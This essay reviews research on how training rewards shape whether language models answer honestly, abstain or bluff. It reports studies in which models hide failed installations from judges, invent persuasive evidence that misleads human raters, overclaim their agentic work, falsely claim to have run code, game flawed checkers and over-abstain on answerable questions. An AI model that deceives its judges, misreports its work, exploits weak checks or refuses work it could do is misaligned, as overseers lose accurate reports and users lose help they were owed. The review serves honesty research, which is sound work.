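The method still worked well in mathematics. Arora and colleagues trained one model with five values of c, adding a sentence to each problem about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, an American competition, the model's error rate was 79.1% when instructed always to attempt an answer. When instructed to be careful and avoid guessing, its error rate was 8.9%, and it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems. When a model trained with the ordinary reward couldn't find a solution, it wrote in its reasoning that it would guess, while this one wrote that it wasn't confident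 and didn't know.

The caution also carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench is a collection of questions with no reliable answer, in fields such as history, medicine and geography. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards abstaining on the right questions, the maths-trained model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting and 0.472 at a less cautious one. An ordinary chatbot version of a similar model scored 0.590.

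In the game Minesweeper, rewarding caution even improved success. The model could clear the board, hit a mine, or play safe until its turns ran out. With no reward for playing safe, it won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With that reward, c, set to 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without the reward, the model made most of its mistakes late in the game, when only a reckless move could still earn anything.

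### What abstention costs

When Wei and colleagues gave abstaining a neutral score, Llama's accuracy was about 6 points lower and Qwen's was 10 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. Some of this loss came from the models no longer making lucky guesses, which few users would miss.

The researchers also tried training a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it never got right in 256 attempts. Qwen then gave wrong answers to 11.3% of questions, slightly fewer than with the neutral score, but it gave right answers to only 9.8%, about half as many. It had become over-cautious, abstaining on many questions that it could have answered.

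Even with the better method, Qwen did poorly on the hardest set of questions. Without documents, it answered 3.6% correctly and 5.3% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Under the researchers' scoring, it would have done slightly better by abstaining on every question.

*KARL* (2026) attributes over-caution to rewards that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes, and proposes a reward that adjusts to what the model currently knows. This isn't guaranteed to work. When Arora and colleagues adjusted the reward to the model's current success rate, they found that the model could stop abstaining during training.

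How many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones depends on how well it can tell them apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this ability from calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which answers to withhold. It would answer every question if the confidence target were 50% and none if the target were 75%.

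Abstention is also much harder to define for long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they admit that counting the falsehoods would be more natural. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 36%, so a model with a confidence target of 75% should refuse to write it. Most readers would rather have the biography, with a warning about the doubtful parts. The experiments on AIME and SimpleQA avoid this problem because each question has one short answer.

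Users may not like abstention either. After training with the neutral score, Qwen abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions it had to answer from memory. A judge following WildBench's instructions would probably give most of those replies a 3 or 4. If developers then used such judges for approval training, they might well undo the effect of the neutral score.

### Obligation in people and in models

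Petrocelli's evidence that people bullshit more when they feel obliged to answer relies on self-ratings. The evidence that models respond to an obligation to answer is better in this respect, because researchers can count how often models answer. When given a single sentence about scoring, GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on most questions to abstaining on almost none.

Ordinary requests can have a similar effect. Dasu and colleagues found that models' rate of inventing things was 21 percentage points higher when the request presented the task as routine work than when it asked a question. An ordinary request was enough for Petrocelli's participants too. But the resemblance between the models and the participants may be superficial, since a model could simply have learned that people usually carry out work requests.

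It's less clear that having to answer makes models indifferent to truth. A model that has to guess does best on a right-or-wrong test by giving the answer it rates most likely, so its estimate of what is true still determines which answer it gives, though no longer whether it answers. And if the instructions call for a best guess, the model isn't passing the guess off as knowledge, so Frankfurt wouldn't call it bullshit. The habit becomes a problem when the model carries it into ordinary conversations, where users don't know it is guessing.

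Knowledgeable scorers did little to deter people who felt they had to answer, and the closest parallel in models is Wei and colleagues' experiment. A checker scored every answer against the truth, but the models still stopped abstaining because abstaining received the same score as a wrong answer. When abstaining scored better than a wrong answer, training with the same checker led the models to abstain on about half of the questions or more.

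## What do models learn when the judge cannot check the answer?

If the judge in training sees only a model's text and has no practical way to find out whether it is true, the judge can reward only the impression an answer makes. Training with such a judge is the model's counterpart to a person expecting that no one will check what they say.

If a true answer and a false one look equally good, they earn the same reward, and training raises or lowers the probability of both by the same factor, so it doesn't favour the false one. Suppose a model gives the right date for a bridge 60% of the time, a wrong date 20% of the time, and "I don't know" otherwise. The judges can't tell which date is right and score either one a point above "I don't know". With the drift penalty β at 0.5, the ideal result of training is 73% right, 24% wrong and 3% "I don't know". The model now rarely says "I don't know",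 but the right date is still three times as likely as the wrong one.

So a judge's inability to check answers isn't enough to detach a model's claims from its beliefs. False answers also have to look better than true ones, as they often will when the truth is disappointing, for example when a model has to report on a task it failed.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when an AI benefits from hiding a failure from a judge who sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then has to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge sees only a log. If the assistant installs CUDA in the normal way, the log records success or failure. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that the log still records a success but omits a failure. Or it can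 stop after installing the drivers, which produces the same log as a hidden failure.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt costs 5 points, and hiding it costs a further r points because the judge dislikes being kept in the dark. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge suspects a hidden failure with probability p. To the judge, that silence costs p × (5 + r) points on average, while an open failure costs 5. Hiding therefore wins if

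p < 5 / (5 + r)

The table shows the average values when r is 1 and CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | Value to a judge with 50% suspicion | Value to a judge with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

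In this setup, hiding errors is the assistant's better strategy unless the judge is at least 83% sure that a lack of error messages means failure. When Lang and colleagues trained a simulated assistant on a simulated judge's choices, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

A more suspicious judge can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. A judge with 90% suspicion values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5. Training then teaches the assistant to attempt a nearly hopeless installation to prove that it isn't hiding one. The researchers call this overjustification, and they call the hiding deceptive inflation. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the judge sees, any suboptimal behaviour learned from the judge's choices must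 involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimization.

In this model, the judge's suspicion never changes, which one could object to. A judge who knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly would value each policy correctly even without seeing the result. But real judges would have to learn how the assistant behaves while training keeps changing it, and the researchers call the case of a perfect judge unrealistic.

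What the assistant in the example does is closer to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, than to bullshitting. It decides to suppress errors before it knows whether there will be any, then reports good news accurately and leaves out the bad. The theorem also concerns only what the reward favours, so it doesn't show how often real training produces the behaviour it favours.

### Judges with three minutes

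Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human judges on two tasks. In the first, a small Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The judges could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, far too much to read in that time. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, judges earned more money for correct judgements.

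For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

In all three set-ups, judges approved more of the model's answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

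| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, judges were wrong more than half the time after training. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so lack of effort does not explain the errors.

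The model invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, it made up economic statistics about open-access journals, and a judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

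Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

### What the reward model couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, the reward models could not check whether the argument was true.

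The model answering the questions usually couldn't see the answer either, because the code cut each passage to about its first 482 tokens. The critics estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained the answer. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the set-up for one of the two question rewards by switching to a newer Llama model, having it reason before answering, and giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

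The original paper's first author told the critics that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier study had lacked it too. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in normal training. On the question task they seem to be right, because a competent developer would not knowingly train a model on passages with the answers cut off.

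The flaw makes the experiment less relevant to ordinary RLHF but more relevant to bullshit. The researchers had accidentally paired a model with little knowledge with a judge that couldn't check its answers. The model picked the same letter almost regardless of the question and invented quotations to support it, which is close to what Frankfurt described. Approval training can't fully explain this behavior, because the model had already answered B 88.5% of the time before that stage.

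The corrected experiment also leaves the main question open, because it gave the passage to both the model and the judge, so we can't tell which of them needed it. A better test would give the passage only to the model. In the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, which came closer to this, only the assistant could see the product table, and false claims rose steeply.

The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, but they point out that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. I would not dismiss the programming result, though, because the reward was meant to be a weak check, and the model learned to pass weak checks, including ones not used in its training.

 

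### How much do judges notice?

In the programming experiment, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the judges had made independent mistakes, the correlation between two judges' verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Wen and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it suggests that the judges largely missed the same errors. Adding more judges of the same kind would then help little, and a model that learned to get past one of them would probably get past the others.

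In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether judges remember which answer they preferred. Fifty people on the survey site Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

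Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had already found it with photographs of faces. The experiment suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers have little basis that a judge could later recall or defend. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Real annotation sites don't swap answers, so they record the label the judge picked. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness.

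Wu told fifteen model judges that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When their first reply gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still noticed the error nearly every time. Explicit pressure to change their minds worked on most of the models, with a median success rate of 91%.

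If judges can't tell which answer is better, their choices start to resemble noise. Wu tested what a reward model learns from noise by swapping a growing share of the labels in a human preference dataset. With 10% swapped, a small reward model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so a developer would be unlikely to notice. With half swapped, the labels carried no information, and the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

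Wu then used these reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. As the number of answers increased, the reward model trained on pure noise gave its picks higher scores, but scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve. The original labels were also just preferences, so this measures a loss of agreement with people rather than a loss of truthfulness.

### Agents that describe their own work

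An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and then reports what it did. Users often read only the report, so they are in the same position as the judge with the log.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, gave nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three model judges examined each of the 1,602 runs. They could open the files the agent had produced and read a digest of its actions, so they could compare its final answer with its work. They marked a run as overclaiming if the answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of that work.

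Overclaiming was the most common fault, found in 31.4% of assessments. The rate was 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy. When judges found that an agent had made up results, they nearly always found overclaiming too. Nearly half of all runs left no output file.

No human scored any of the runs, and the judges often disagreed. At least one judge saw overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three did in only 12.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it scored its own work noticeably more leniently. That leniency can't explain the whole range. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had never marked itself for overclaiming and had always marked Gemini, the other two judges would still average 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.3% for Gemini. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 is less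 certain, because one harsh judge could account for nearly all of Claude's rate.

Brueckner and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to any training choice. Approval training may have taught agents to overclaim, but they might also have learned the style of confident reports from their training text, or lost track of what they had done. The wide range does suggest that an agent can be capable without overclaiming.

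Some models have also reported actions they couldn't have taken. In 2025, the research lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and defended the claim when users questioned it.

Halstead and Westover explain how a reward could encourage a model to misreport how it reached its answer. Suppose a user asks a model to follow a particular procedure, and the model takes a shortcut in its private reasoning. A reward model that can't see the reasoning can judge only the answer. Other things being equal, it will score the answer higher if the model claims to have followed the procedure than if the model admits the shortcut.

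A model benefits from falsely claiming to have followed a procedure only if its shortcut gives the same result. Otherwise, it may do better to admit some uncertainty, since judges are likely to be more lenient about an error that comes with a warning. In a test involving code for finding prime factors, o3-mini misreported its reasoning more often when a comment that the number was prime made the shortcut safer. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that a reward taught o3-mini to misreport its reasoning.

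More direct evidence comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI, who studied versions of o3 saved during a single training run. Seeking a grader's approval is hard to distinguish from trying to do the task well, because both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

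On coding and alignment tasks, versions of the model saved during a single training run frequently chose what they believed the grader wanted over what users or developers wanted, and this tendency grew as training went on. Because the versions come from the same run, they are better evidence about the effects of training than any comparison of finished models. But the run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human approval, or of judges who can't check the answer.

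## How reliable must checking be before honesty pays?

Judges can often check one answer to a question but not the other. For example, if a model has to say whether a computer program works, the answer "buggy" can come with an input that makes the program fail, but no number of passed tests can confirm the answer "correct".

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov study when training on questions like this teaches a model to bluff. The model gets a reward of b whenever it says "correct", even if the program is buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input as proof, and it gets r if a checker accepts the proof and nothing otherwise. On buggy programs, the checker accepts the model's proofs at a rate p, which the researchers measured before training.

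One of their buggy programs should find the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the program returns 7. A model earns r for supplying this example and b for calling the program correct, even though in the second case it has found nothing out.

### When bluffing beats trying

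On a buggy program, bluffing earns b every time, and an honest attempt earns p × r on average. The researchers trained with GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average for their group, but left out its usual division by the standard deviation. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, their expected scores relative to the group's average are

bluff: ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)

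attempt: (k / n) × (pr − b)

The mix of bluffs and attempts affects the size of these scores but not which one is positive. Training favours bluffing if pr/b is below 1 and honesty if it is above 1.

Suppose p is 0.7 and b is 0.8. If r is 1, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and a bluff earns 0.8, so pr/b is 0.875 and bluffing earns more. In a group of eight answers split evenly between the two, the average reward is 0.75, so bluffs score 0.05 above average and attempts 0.05 below. Raising r to 1.2 increases the average reward for an attempt to 0.84 and pr/b to 1.05, so training then reinforces honesty.

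There is no fixed level of reliability at which honesty starts to earn more reward than bluffing. The reward for a proven claim has to be more than 1/p times the reward for an unchecked one, where p is the share of the model's proofs that the checker accepts. If half the proofs are accepted, the reward must be more than twice as large, but if 90% are, it only needs to be about 1.1 times as large. p depends on the model as well as the checker, since even a perfect checker will reject most proofs from a model that is bad at finding bugs. A weaker model may therefore learn to bluff under the same reward that keeps a stronger one honest.

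Arora and colleagues found a similar boundary in their maze, where an agent could learn a useful policy if the reward for retreating to safety was lower than the agent's success rate at reaching the goal. However, the researchers wanted the agent to retreat in some cases, so their guaranteed reward was for a desired behavior.

### When the unchecked claim is true

The comparison so far covers only buggy programs, but half the programs in training were correct. For those, answering "correct" earns b and answering "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". This also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct, because a change that raises the probability of that answer for one program tends to raise it for others.

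Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ (kappa), for the spillover. Honesty then grows at a given step of training only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

Strictly, p gives more weight to programs on which the model's verdict still varies. Kappa is large when the model's verdicts still vary on many correct programs and when training on one program strongly affects its verdicts on others. At the start of training, kappa was close to 1 for both code models in the study, so the reward for a proven bug had to be about twice as large as the simple comparison suggests.

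Kappa shrinks during training because the model learns nothing more from a correct program once it calls that program correct in every answer. If pr/b starts between 1 and 1 + κ, honesty should therefore fall at first and recover later, provided the model still attempts proofs by then.

The researchers checked this explanation by training one code model on buggy programs alone, with pr/b at 1.25. The share of buggy programs it called buggy rose to 92%, whereas that share fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps when correct programs were included. But by step 30 the model trained on buggy programs alone no longer called any correct program correct, so leaving correct programs out isn't a practical remedy.

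### Tests on logic, code and maths

Most of the experiments used logic problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got a set of facts and if-then rules and had to say whether a conclusion followed from them. It could give a chain of rules to prove that the conclusion followed, or list everything that did follow to prove that it didn't. A checker could have verified both verdicts, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded an unproved "it follows" with b so that this verdict would correspond to "correct" in the code task.

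They also trained two code models and a small model that solved grade-school maths problems. In the maths test, answering "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, so bluffing meant claiming ignorance.

They counted honesty as having survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the problems where it could bluff, and as having collapsed if it did so on 20% or fewer. In the table, "extra training" means an earlier phase that raised p by rewarding only valid proofs.

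| Task | p before training | Highest pr/b at which honesty collapsed in every run | Lowest pr/b at which it survived in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, shorter proofs, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, longer proofs, extra training | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
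| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which supports the prediction, made with no fitted constants. However, most of these limits rest on a single run, and the gap for code is wide. At 1.25, the Qwen code model identified no buggy programs by step 30, but identified 39% of them by the end of training. Kappa predicts this fall and recovery, but the run ended too early to show how far the recovery would go.

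In the maths test, the harshest penalty for wrong answers led the model to say "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model can evidently become indifferent to whether "I don't know" is true, too, if that answer is rewarded enough and nobody checks it.

### Why random pay can't rescue honesty

In two of the seven conditions, honesty survived slightly below 1, where it should collapse according to the simple comparison. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that p can change during training. A checker rewards only valid proofs, so the model gets better at producing them, and an attempt that wasn't worth making at the start may become worth making.

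They tested this on the logic problems with a control they call a lottery. It gave the honest verdict a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the model's proof was valid. The lottery and the checker therefore gave the same average reward at first.

With pr/b at 0.95, an attempt had to succeed about 81% of the time to match the reward from bluffing, and the model's attempts initially succeeded 77% of the time. In all four runs with the real checker, honesty fell, to 6% in one run, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the success rate rose to 86% or 87%. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. The researchers estimate that avoiding hard problems accounts for only about one point of a 12-point rise in the validity of the model's proofs.

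The race in the title is between bluffing, which spreads, and honest attempts, which improve. A model gets better at proofs only while it attempts them. At a reliability of 0.80, the model stopped attempting proofs before its attempts were good enough to compete with bluffing. At 0.93, one of two runs recovered in time. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker and in none with the lottery.

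In both runs with random rewards above the threshold, the model stayed honest, but its proofs did not improve. The average reward determines which way training pushes the model at first, but only actually checking the proofs can change that direction later.

### Checkers that make mistakes

The lottery accepts good and bad proofs equally often, but most real checkers do better. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified model of GRPO, training improves accuracy only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones should eventually produce a model as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If the two rates are reversed, training makes the model worse. The threshold in *Honesty Is a Race* is a version of this rule, with the reward for the unchecked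 claim in place of the rate of wrongly accepted answers.

This is encouraging for anyone relying on fallible judges, but it assumes the checker's mistakes are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it but still did most of the sums correctly, and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's overall error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. Human judges probably make systematic mistakes too, since those in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment seem to have missed largely the same errors.

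Flaws that occur naturally in tests may do less harm than flaws that researchers design. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, which found that the tests for at least a quarter of the tasks examined accepted a wrong solution. Zhang trained three small models on a different set with weak tests. Over 400 steps, wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common, and the main model did almost as well on new problems as one trained with much more thorough tests. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit such tests.

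A developer doesn't necessarily have to check every answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated cheating in one coding task by auditing a fifth of the answers that passed a weak test. Auditing a tenth wasn't enough with the same method, and the penalty for detected cheating had to be larger than the penalty for an ordinary failure.

### Paying too much for honesty

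Bluffing wins when honest attempts earn too little reward, but a very large reward for proven bugs can also cause errors. A strong push to say "buggy" about buggy programs can also spill over and make the model say it about correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements from before training to predict that this would begin at a pr/b of about 2.2 in both code models. The table shows how often each model was right about buggy and correct programs, before and after training.

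| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs | Qwen: correct programs | Phi: buggy programs | Phi: correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of correct programs buggy, even though they were never rewarded for doing so. The test had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so averaging a model's two columns gives its overall accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was 73% before training, 77% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi's rose from 69.5% to 72% at a ratio of 2 but was unchanged at a ratio of 3.

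The extra reward made the models more willing to report bugs but no better at telling which programs had them. They resemble an intelligence analyst who accuses more countries of having weapons programmes for fear of missing one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the two models' results are very similar.

A developer also can't solve this by giving no reward for "correct". The model would then get the same reward for either verdict on a correct program, so nothing would stop it from calling every program buggy. Logic problems are easier in this respect because both verdicts can come with proof. The logic models stayed at least 90% honest throughout the extra training, which gave no reward for unproved claims.

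In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a model to stop endorsing false mathematical statements, and the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. The parallel that Bottman and Oblomkov see with their own code models is weaker than it looks, because before training the *Euston* model often ran out of space without reaching a verdict. Cheng and colleagues' other figures imply that when it did reach a verdict on a true statement, it said "false" about 65% of the time, so by that measure the model improved.

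### Generous pay first, then less

Practice raises the success rate, so a model that has already improved can stay honest under a reward that would have taught it to bluff at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend training with real checks at a generous ratio, then lowering the reward once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 after the cut.

The extra training raised the success rate on the logic problems with longer proofs from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then switched to a reward under which pr/b was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs of each model, the original model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before ending between 20% and 47%, while the improved model's never dropped below 67% and ended around 80%.

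On the shorter proofs, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The model stayed at least 89% honest. Bluffs reappeared after the cut and rose to about 8% of answers before declining. When the first 100 steps used the lottery instead of the checker, the model's proofs didn't improve, and its honesty dropped to 29% after the cut before recovering.

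This comparison isn't quite even, because the models that started generously had 100 or 200 more steps of training. All three runs on longer proofs also began from the same improved model. But the lottery result suggests that extra training alone isn't what prevented the fall.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers "it follows" to every logic problem may have lost the ability to tell which conclusions follow, or it may have stopped using that ability. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations before training to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the shorter proofs. Given a random problem of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

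The models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of problem, so ignorance can't explain why the models gave almost the same verdict on both. Consistent lying doesn't fit either, because a consistent liar would deny the conclusions that do follow, and the collapsed models rarely did that. Their verdicts had come to depend on what was rewarded and hardly at all on what they represented as true, which makes this one of the clearest cases of trained indifference to truth.

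The probe's scores also shifted. With its original cutoff, it would have classed between 55% and 98% of the invalid conclusions as valid, so one could argue that the models' beliefs had partly moved towards their claims. The probe may also have picked up the answer the model was about to give, because the model almost always told the truth before training, so that answer was nearly always the right one. But the collapsed models gave the same verdict almost every time, so that verdict can't explain why the probe's scores still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones.

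### From proofs to approval

The experiments differ greatly from ordinary approval training. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, were trained for at most 200 steps at a given reward, and chose between two options. Bottman and Oblomkov also designed the reward to allow bluffing. They had tests that would have exposed every buggy program, but chose not to use those tests so that the buggy programs would represent bugs that real tests miss.

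The threshold also depends on the training method. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, they calculate that it would fall to about 0.77 for the logic model on shorter proofs, though they didn't train a model that way. No person judged any of the answers.

The part that should carry over to approval training is the basic comparison, in which training favours whichever kind of answer earns more on average. The ratio r/b doesn't carry over, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If f is the score for an honest attempt that fails, honesty pays when

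p × r + (1 − p) × f > b

Suppose judges give 3 points to an answer with good evidence, 2 to a confident claim they can't check, and 0 to an honest attempt that fails. Honest attempts then score higher on average than uncheckable claims only if they succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If judges give failed attempts 1 point instead, the threshold drops to half. Judges could therefore encourage honesty by penalizing failure less, as well as by rewarding evidence more. This conclusion rests on assumed scores, and none of these experiments measured how real judges score each kind of answer.

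The claim that approval resembles the lottery is also a conjecture, though Wu's experiment with swapped choices gives it some support. If approval depends only weakly on whether the evidence is good, it would do little to help a model that starts to bluff improve its honest attempts, and the model might not recover as the logic models did.

Spillover could matter even more. Most of what a good chatbot says confidently is true, and judges are right to approve of it. If the model learns from those answers that confidence wins approval, it may also answer confidently when it doesn't know, much as the code models learned to say "correct" from programs that were correct. Approval training could then encourage bluffing even if judges never preferred a bluff to an honest answer.

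## Which forms of checking make models more truthful?

Developers can give a judge evidence beyond the answer itself, such as what happened after the user took the advice, documents that bear on the claims, or signals from inside the model. All of these should make a false claim more likely to reduce the model's reward, but they differ greatly in how expensive they are and how they fail.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

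Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who built the simulated shop, also tried delaying the judge's verdict. In *RLHS*, they argue that a customer who rates a chat as soon as it ends is rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot can inflate. In their method, a simulated customer first decides what to buy, and a simulator then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs. The judge chooses the better of two chats only after seeing that result. The chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys, but not how the simulated product turns out.

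A score called true utility measured how well customers really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who spends $566 on an oven when the cheapest suitable one costs $471 scores 0.83.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants first rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it had what they needed, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

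| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so the second chatbot lost very little approval by giving good advice. Immediate ratings were a problem in this experiment because they barely distinguished good advice from bad.

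Training with outcomes also helped on other subjects. On one set of hallucination tests, the model trained with outcomes scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to deceive, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. That seems right, but a simulator can't penalize a wrong opening date for a bridge if it lacks the correct one. The shop, by contrast, had a table of facts to draw on. Many false claims also have no consequences that a user would notice, and the researchers accept that their method may struggle when consequences take a long time to appear.

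### Checking claims against sources

For factual questions, a developer can have a program look things up. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this for long answers. One model splits an answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

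F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

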